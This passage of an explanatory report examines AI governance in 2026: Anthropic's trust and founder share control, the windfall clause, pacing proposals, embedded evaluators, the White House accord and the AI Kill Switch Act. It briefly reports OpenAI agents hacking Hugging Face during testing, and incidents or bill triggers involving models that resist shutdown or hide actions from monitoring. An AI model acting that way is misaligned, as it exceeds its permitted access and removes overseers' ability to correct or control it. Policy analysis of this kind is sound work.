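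In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Jesse Fried said the directors were no more constrained than their predecessors had been in 2023, though he did not expect them to do anything drastic soon. Fried and Reiter also doubt that the attorneys general have the means or political strength to enforce the mission if the Foundation neglects it.

Musk, who had left the board in 2018, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had broken its founding agreement. He wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit company and remove Altman. Musk owned xAI, a competing developer, so he could have gained commercially from winning. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the cost of the technology had already made a pure nonprofit impossible. A federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, after former directors testified that Altman had misled them.

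### What a public benefit corporation has to do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The law does not set weights for these interests, so directors could give profit a weight of 20% or 80%. If they are well informed and have no personal conflict of interest, a court will uphold any decision that some person of sound judgement would have approved. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance, though shareholders with a large enough holding can.

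This form of company protects directors who choose to give up profit, but it rarely forces them to. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of this structure. The record demand in November suggests that most buyers either didn't mind it or expected directors to give up little profit.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic added a second safeguard in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms, choose their successors in consultation with the company, and own no stake in it. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors. At first it could elect one of the five directors, and its share was to grow to a majority as time passed and the company raised more money.

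In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of its board. Fried and Reiter count four of seven, including Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, whose shares were worth about $20 billion at the IPO price. The majority was meant to check commercial pressure, but it depended on someone who ran the business and owned a large stake in it. Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause two months earlier, so that decision did not test the new majority.

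The trustees' expertise has also changed. The first five included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, noted in mid-2026 that only three trustees remained: Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist; and Ben Bernanke, an economist. They may judge economic or military dangers well, but none specializes in the risk of losing control of AI.

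Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by three lawyers who advised on the trust's design. Anthropic didn't publish the size of that majority, which was to grow over time. Some board decisions could also require the votes of 61% of directors. Four of seven directors is only 57%, so the trust's directors would have needed another vote on those decisions.

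Fried thinks the shareholders' override made the arrangement workable, because trustees who fear removal won't go too far. Fried and Reiter add that investors would probably not use the override if humanity were clearly in danger. But the hard decisions are likely to come while the danger is still disputed, when investors would find it easiest to think the trustees were being unreasonable.

### What the 2026 listing changed

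Anthropic's listing documents moved power from outside investors to the founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?* reports that the public bought Class A shares, which together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters. A company called Founder LLC holds the other 50.1% through a single Class F share. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can outvote all public shareholders combined on these matters.

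The trust still elects a majority of the board, and the founders' votes decide who fills the other seats. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but the directors it elects presumably could. The trust's power exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent oversight. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating committee.

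When Gioino described Anthropic's mission in June as one that Wall Street could veto, investors could still overrule the company's trust. After the listing, the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to thezvi. The trust is therefore now better protected from outside shareholders than from the people with the largest fortunes in the company. Employees get votes on certain matters through Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This gives more influence to staff who want to give their money away, but their charities still gain from a higher share price.

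The founders' control can also end. If fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer couldn't replace all the directors at once.

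| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Who elects directors** | The Foundation elects all of them | The trust elects a majority, and the founders have 50.1% of the votes for the rest |
| **Financial stake** | 26% for the Foundation in October 2025 | None for the trust, about $20 billion for each founder |
| **How directors weigh safety** | Only the mission counts | They balance the mission with profit and other interests |
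| **Who can step in** | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Founders and employees together |

Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. The founders are therefore legally free to accept a costly delay, but whether they would do so depends more on these seven people than on the structure.

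### The windfall clause

A company could also promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a binding commitment that works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher profits. The brackets depend on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Part of the profit, as a share of gross world product | Share the company gives away |
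|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or 9.8% of the profit.

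No company earns anything like that today. Gross world product is now roughly $120 trillion, so the first bracket covers profits up to about $120 billion. If Nvidia had signed the clause and sustained its latest quarterly profit for a year, it would earn $261 billion and owe about $1.4 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing.

This makes the promise cheap to sign early. For a company with a 1% chance of reaching $5 trillion, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the present cost at less than $1 billion. They argue that this low cost would probably make the promise legal under American law, because courts judge a gift by its expected cost when directors approve it. They acknowledge that companies might use accounting tricks to avoid paying, and that taxes might be a better solution. But a tax needs political support, and a national tax might not share the money with other countries.

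### Sharing profit and wanting to win

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause to share profit after companies earn it, not to weaken the urge to win. They want the money to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to reduce inequality. One of their requirements is that signatories always have an incentive to earn more, so that they don't try to escape the clause. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists similar aims for sharing AI profits, but doesn't include slowing a race.

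The stopping rule in *Racing to Ruin* gives a rough idea of how much the clause might slow a company. In the paper's model, a firm stops developing when the hazard reaches the proportional gain in profit from continuing. Giving away a tenth of its profit at every level would not change that proportional gain, so the firm would stop at the same point.

The windfall clause has a small effect, which arises because its rates rise with profit. At a profit of $5 trillion, the company keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar but an average of 90.2 cents per dollar overall. Its proportional gain is therefore 0.8 ÷ 0.902, or 89%, of what it would be without the clause. A firm that would have stopped at a hazard of 0.3 a year would stop at 0.27. The clause would not change the stopping point of a company with profit below the first threshold.

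The clause might do more by making it less frightening to lose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more care when enmity is lower, meaning that a rival's success is less bad for them. With a lead of 0.2, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.5. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that sharing benefits across borders could reduce hostile competition between countries. But the money would go to humanity broadly, so it would do little for the shareholders of a company that lost. It also wouldn't compensate a scientist for losing the credit, or reassure an executive who thinks a rival would misuse the technology.

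OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns was a stronger limit, because investors would have kept nothing above it. That is probably why new investors wanted to remove it.

### The need for capital

The usual defence of raising so much money is that a developer without it would fall behind, and could then neither study the most capable models nor influence how others use them. Anthropic gave this as part of its explanation for no longer promising to pause alone. There is some evidence of such influence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies similar to Anthropic's within about eight months of its first one in 2023. But all three companies later added conditions that depended on what their competitors did, so companies can also copy each other's exceptions.

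A counterargument is that companies with these structures still face profit pressure because they need capital. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 to accept Microsoft's money and later removed the profit cap partly to get SoftBank's. Fried told Gioino that once OpenAI needed funds, nobody chose its structure because it was the best one possible. If that structure lowered the price of a future share sale, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax their conditions.

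Anthropic's listing is a counterexample so far. In 2024 Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* treated the company's need to raise more money as a threat to its independence. Two years later, Anthropic sold a record amount of stock and its founders stayed firmly in charge. Investors were eager enough to accept little control, but a company with weaker finances might not get such terms. Voting control also doesn't release Anthropic from its computing contracts or stop its staff from leaving for a competitor.

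Even a board that resists all this pressure governs only one company. Fried and Reiter argue that if the board turns down a profitable but dangerous project, companies without such a board will rush to take it up, and the engineers who wanted to build it can leave to work for them.

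## Agreements and laws to slow development

A limit on every developer would weaken the main excuse for hurrying, which is that others will hurry anyway. In 2026, executives, state lawmakers and members of Congress proposed several. Some proposals would let outsiders see more of what companies are doing, some would make companies responsible for more of the harm they cause, and some would bind all companies to the same rule. Hardly any would reduce the reward for being first. By early December, outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, but no agreement or federal law limited how fast an American company could develop AI.

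### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to work as agents or to deceive people in serious ways. He said he changed his mind because AI had begun helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. The hack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

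Under the pacing described in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. A company might, for example, delay a large training run or a release, but pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", according to the essay. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

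The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the plan:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei thought regulation of all American frontier developers would work best, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. He wanted companies to begin voluntarily because laws take time.

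Three rivals replied within days. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and made the only specific promise of the three, to give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reposted his own suggestion that competitors examine each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In July he had proposed an industry standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

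### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with a desk, a badge and a company laptop, while an ordinary outside tester gets a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks. The embedded evaluator can check whether staff follow the safety practices that the company advertises, and can see models that it hasn't released. In Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model, hidden AI models make it more tempting to break an agreement, so this access could help to sustain one.

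On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has much less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. By 5 November METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

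OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo, for instance, is sending a team of six for four months. It can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

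Both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Such restrictions are hard to avoid, because the facts a company most wants to keep from its rivals may be the ones readers need to judge the danger. But a pacing agreement might need less disclosure than a full risk assessment, because rivals would mainly want to know whether a company had kept within the agreed limit. An evaluator could answer that without explaining how the company trains its models.

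The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. In September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, and Anthropic is funding Accenture's part directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture sells services built on Anthropic's models, so it seems not to meet that standard.

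METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* still criticises it because some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic for understating how fast its research was accelerating. Anthropic has said that in the long term, funding for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources.

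### The White House accord

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of controls:

- technical controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, and that keep them from hacking other systems
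- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies choose their own auditors and testing methods, and the accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

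In Gan's model, the accord does not slow development, because each developer can still put as much computing power as it likes into capability research and gains as much as before by arriving early.

Audits could still make development safer without slowing it, and the accord has had some effect. When OpenAI announced its four evaluators, it said they supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge of employee-like access, so thezvi suspected a retreat. A shared promise can raise the standard for careless companies, but companies that had offered more on their own can also use it as an excuse to do less.

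The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A law could add penalties, but it would not slow anyone down unless it also regulated the pace of development.

### A waiting period between models

Amodei proposed a limit on the speed of AI development in a second essay on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the essay's five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks before they train a frontier model, use it internally or release it. They would have to submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. Authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities. A developer would have to wait about 60 to 90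 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

The waiting period is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human involvement. A fixed wait matters more as research gets faster. The table assumes that a developer makes no progress on the next generation of models while it waits.

| Time to build each generation | Generations a year with no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
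|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6 months** | 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| **4 months** | 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| **1 month** | 12 | 8.2 | 4 | 3 |

If AI cut the time needed to build each generation from six months to one, a developer with no wait would produce six times as many generations a year. With a 60-day wait, it would produce fewer than three times as many. Real developers could keep working with older models during the wait, so the rule would slow them less than the table shows.

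This is also one of the few proposals that would reduce the advantage of being first. A leading developer could still sell its new model immediately, but for two or three months it couldn't use the model to pull further ahead, which would give rivals time to catch up.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself. It has also postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its security and safety work isn't ready. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay.

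If the postponement delayed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, it would reduce the value of a company worth $1.75 trillion by about 1.1%, or $19 billion, at the 10% discount rate used earlier. Investors don't seem to have expected such a loss, as CNBC reported that the shares rose 5% on the day of the essay. Anthropic had released new top models three weeks before, and smaller research projects were continuing. The delay is a real concession that no rival had to match, but Anthropic can end it at any time.

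Amodei conceded that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that Amodei's legal principles would be enough either, because a company could write the required risk reports without changing anything important. A regulator's power to block models is harder to evade, if the regulator can recognise which ones are dangerous.

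### What lawmakers have proposed

On 3 September, five state lawmakers who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California published *A JOINT STATEMENT OF STATE LEGISLATIVE SPONSORS OF FRONTIER AI SAFETY LAWS* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on every frontier developer to immediately establish a jointly negotiated "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could check. They didn't see it as a replacement for legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. The developers have not announced one. The White House accord, which came less than four weeks later, includes outside checks but does not cover pace.

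The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the government intervene after something goes wrong. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Lieu is a Democrat, and his co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, is a Republican.

The US AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to restrict, suspend or shut down their models, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it if a model resisted being shut down, hid its actions from monitoring or pursued a goal its developer never intended. The department could also issue an order if a model's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. The response would have to be proportionate, so officials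 might first tell a company to disable one ability or reduce the model's computing power.

The bill covers systems only if they took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and the company offers them to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from them. This protects small companies. As described, though, the bill might not cover a model that a company used only internally, and the Hugging Face hack began in an internal test.

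Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $185 million a day, so a company that had to shut down its main models could lose far more by obeying than it would pay in fines. The fine alone is too small to make a company obey, though it would have other reasons to do so, such as the risk of a court order and the anger of its customers.

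The Frontier Act, also from the summer, would act earlier. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would require audits that depend on a company's revenue and resources, and would let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a far more drastic bill, which would permanently ban the development of superintelligence and so remove it as a goal for companies to compete over, at least in the United States.

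None of these bills has become law. In mid-September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The Senate had no timetable for voting on its AI bills, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, when sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed.

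### Paying for harm

Liability changes incentives without requiring anyone to decide on a safe speed. If courts make a company pay for the harm it causes, the company has to count some of the damage to others as its own cost. In his second essay, Amodei opposes weakening existing liability law. A company that complied with AI regulations would still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei also rejects the view that liability alone would be enough.

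He is clearly right about that for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $1.75 trillion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1.75 trillion, so its expected loss is $17.5 billion. Even with perfect courts, the company would take into account less than a fifth of the expected harm. Liability works much better for harms of a few million or a few billion dollars.

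In November, California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as showing a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face hack. Bonta also accused the company of having a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. A case like this can take years, and OpenAI will release many more models before it ends.

### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

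Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second of Amodei's steps. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without asking whether it did any good. Companies that lose such a case can owe their victims three times the damage. Even if its only purpose is safety, a joint slowdown can raise profits while customers get fewer new models, as in the earlier example of two developers that release models half as often.

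Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an antitrust case may discourage useful cooperation, even if the companies would win. Companies could test each other's models, share accident reports, pool computing power for safety work or agree to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Some of these carry much more antitrust risk than others. A joint pause might reduce what the companies sell, while joint testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, doesn't.

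The companies also have less official guidance than they once did. In guidelines from 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission accepted that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers may benefit. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2024. The same year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

Felstead suggests new guidance, or a law modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing. A partial precedent dates from 1984. Companies that register a joint research venture with the government owe only actual damages, rather than triple, if they lose an antitrust case. Congress has not passed a similar law for AI. Such a law could protect agreements on safety tests and the timing of large training runs, but not on prices, customers or staff pay.

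An antitrust exemption would only permit companies to agree on a limit, and one determined holdout could still ruin the agreement. If the government set the limit by law, it would bind even the companies that didn't want it, and they wouldn't need to make a deal with each other. Competitors may legally lobby together for a law, even one that restricts competition, so they can jointly ask the government for a limit that they might not be allowed to agree on in private.

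### "Then slow down"

President Trump rejected the calls for pacing two days after Amodei's first essay. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that if the companies think they are going too fast, they are free to slow down now, without a law or an exemption.

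Sacks is right that AI companies can act alone, as OpenAI did with its two pauses and Anthropic did by postponing a training run. But these delays were short, and in Gan's model one developer's restraint reduces the risk far less than a common rule would. Sacks's argument is stronger as a test of sincerity, since a company that says it needs a law should at least be taking the cheap precautions that don't depend on one.

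Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, gave a similar answer at a conference in September, ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports. He said a company shouldn't release a product if it isn't confident that the product is safe. That is good advice for most products, since a manufacturer that sells dangerous goods will lose customers and lawsuits. It is less helpful for AI because the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and it can happen before there is a product, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing.

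Nvidia earns more from the race than any other company, which is a reason to examine Huang's argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong. He may simply believe the danger is small. If so, the disagreement is about the size of the risk, and changing his financial interest wouldn't settle it.

### Rules that protect the leaders

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because new companies would struggle with the cost of regulation while Anthropic and other rich companies could easily afford it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. On this view, established companies often ask for rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves, which would answer Trump's question. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who welcomed embedded evaluators,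 also warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

The objection applies to some rules more than others. The Kill Switch Act exempts companies that earn less than $500 million a year from the system in question, and the Frontier Act takes account of a company's resources. A waiting period that applied only to the most capable models would hurt the leaders most, because companies with less capable models could continue at full speed. Licences for every developer, or limits on open-weight models, would be much more likely to protect Anthropic and OpenAI. Critics can therefore judge a proposal by its text without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

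### China

The strongest argument against an American slowdown is that China might not join it. Amodei partly agrees, and fears that if the United States held back and China then broke an agreement, AI could give China geopolitical dominance. In his first essay he therefore also called for tighter controls on chips and better protection against the theft of models. He proposed four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. The third level was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

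China's government has little reason to like this combination. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The New Indian Express cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leading country pauses while the one behind rushes to overtake it. The solution in that model is for the country behind to become more worried about a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips doesn't have the same effect.

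Each side would also have to check what the other was doing. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but didn't ban tests underground. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. An AI training run is much harder to recognise from outside. The blog Continuations replies that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other either, and still built a system for verifying nuclear limits that has lasted more than fifty years. But that system relied on inspectors and measurable materials, so an agreement on AI would probably need inspectors inside data centres too.

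How long the United States can slow down without China and still stay ahead depends on the size of its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, equivalent to a lead of one to two years, and that safety rules would use up very little of it. ChinaTalk's more recent estimate of the gap is six to seven months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, and the extra year or two that Amodei would like would use up all of it. Chinese developers would probably slow down too, since they learn from American ones, though perhaps not by as much. The risk of losing the lead to China is therefore a weak objection to a delay of weeks but a strong one to a delay of years.

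The United States and China have discussed AI, but neither government has announced a limit on the pace of development. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

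### Money in politics

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in a January 2026 essay Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very difficult to restrain it at all. One way money from AI could prevent restraint is by funding political opposition to it.

Federal lobbying is the smaller part of the companies' political spending. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, which covered many subjects besides AI. Nvidia spent about $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These sums are trivial for the companies, so cost hardly limits how much they lobby. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $3 million roughly every 25 minutes.

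Much more money went into the 2026 elections. The largest groups had announced their sums by early that year, before most of the campaigning.

| Group | Main backers | What it wants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife | A light national standard in place of state laws | $125 million raised in 2025 |
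| **Meta's political groups** | Meta | State politicians who favour the AI industry | $65 million planned |
| **Public First Action** | Anthropic, among others | Candidates who favour AI safeguards | $20 million from Anthropic; a target of $50 million to $75 million in total |

So the side that wanted lighter rules started with several times as much money as the side that wanted stricter ones. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was helping to fund a campaign against state AI laws in the same year that OpenAI endorsed employees' calls for a way to pace development. He also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump. On the other side, Amodei promised in June "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing frontier models and on jobs lost to AI.

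In the Illinois primaries, Leading the Future supported two former members of Congress, Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina, a group funded by Public First Action spent about $1.6 million to support Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary. The results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because many of the advertisements were about subjects other than AI. They also don't show that the spending worked, because donors often choose candidates who are likely to win anyway, and Foushee might have won without the help.

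In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted the ban. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier safety laws. The industry's money evidently doesn't always get it the laws it wants, particularly when a proposal is unpopular and in the news.

Influence is harder to see when a bill changes before anyone votes on it. New York's governor signed the state's safety law only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's, which the industry disliked less. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the New York law and was running for Congress. A campaign like that can make other politicians more cautious whether or not the candidate wins, and a decision not to introduce a bill doesn't appear in voting records. Such pressure may partly explain why there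 is no federal limit on the pace of development. But fear of China, a slow Congress, or a president who didn't believe in the danger could each have produced the same outcome without the industry's money.
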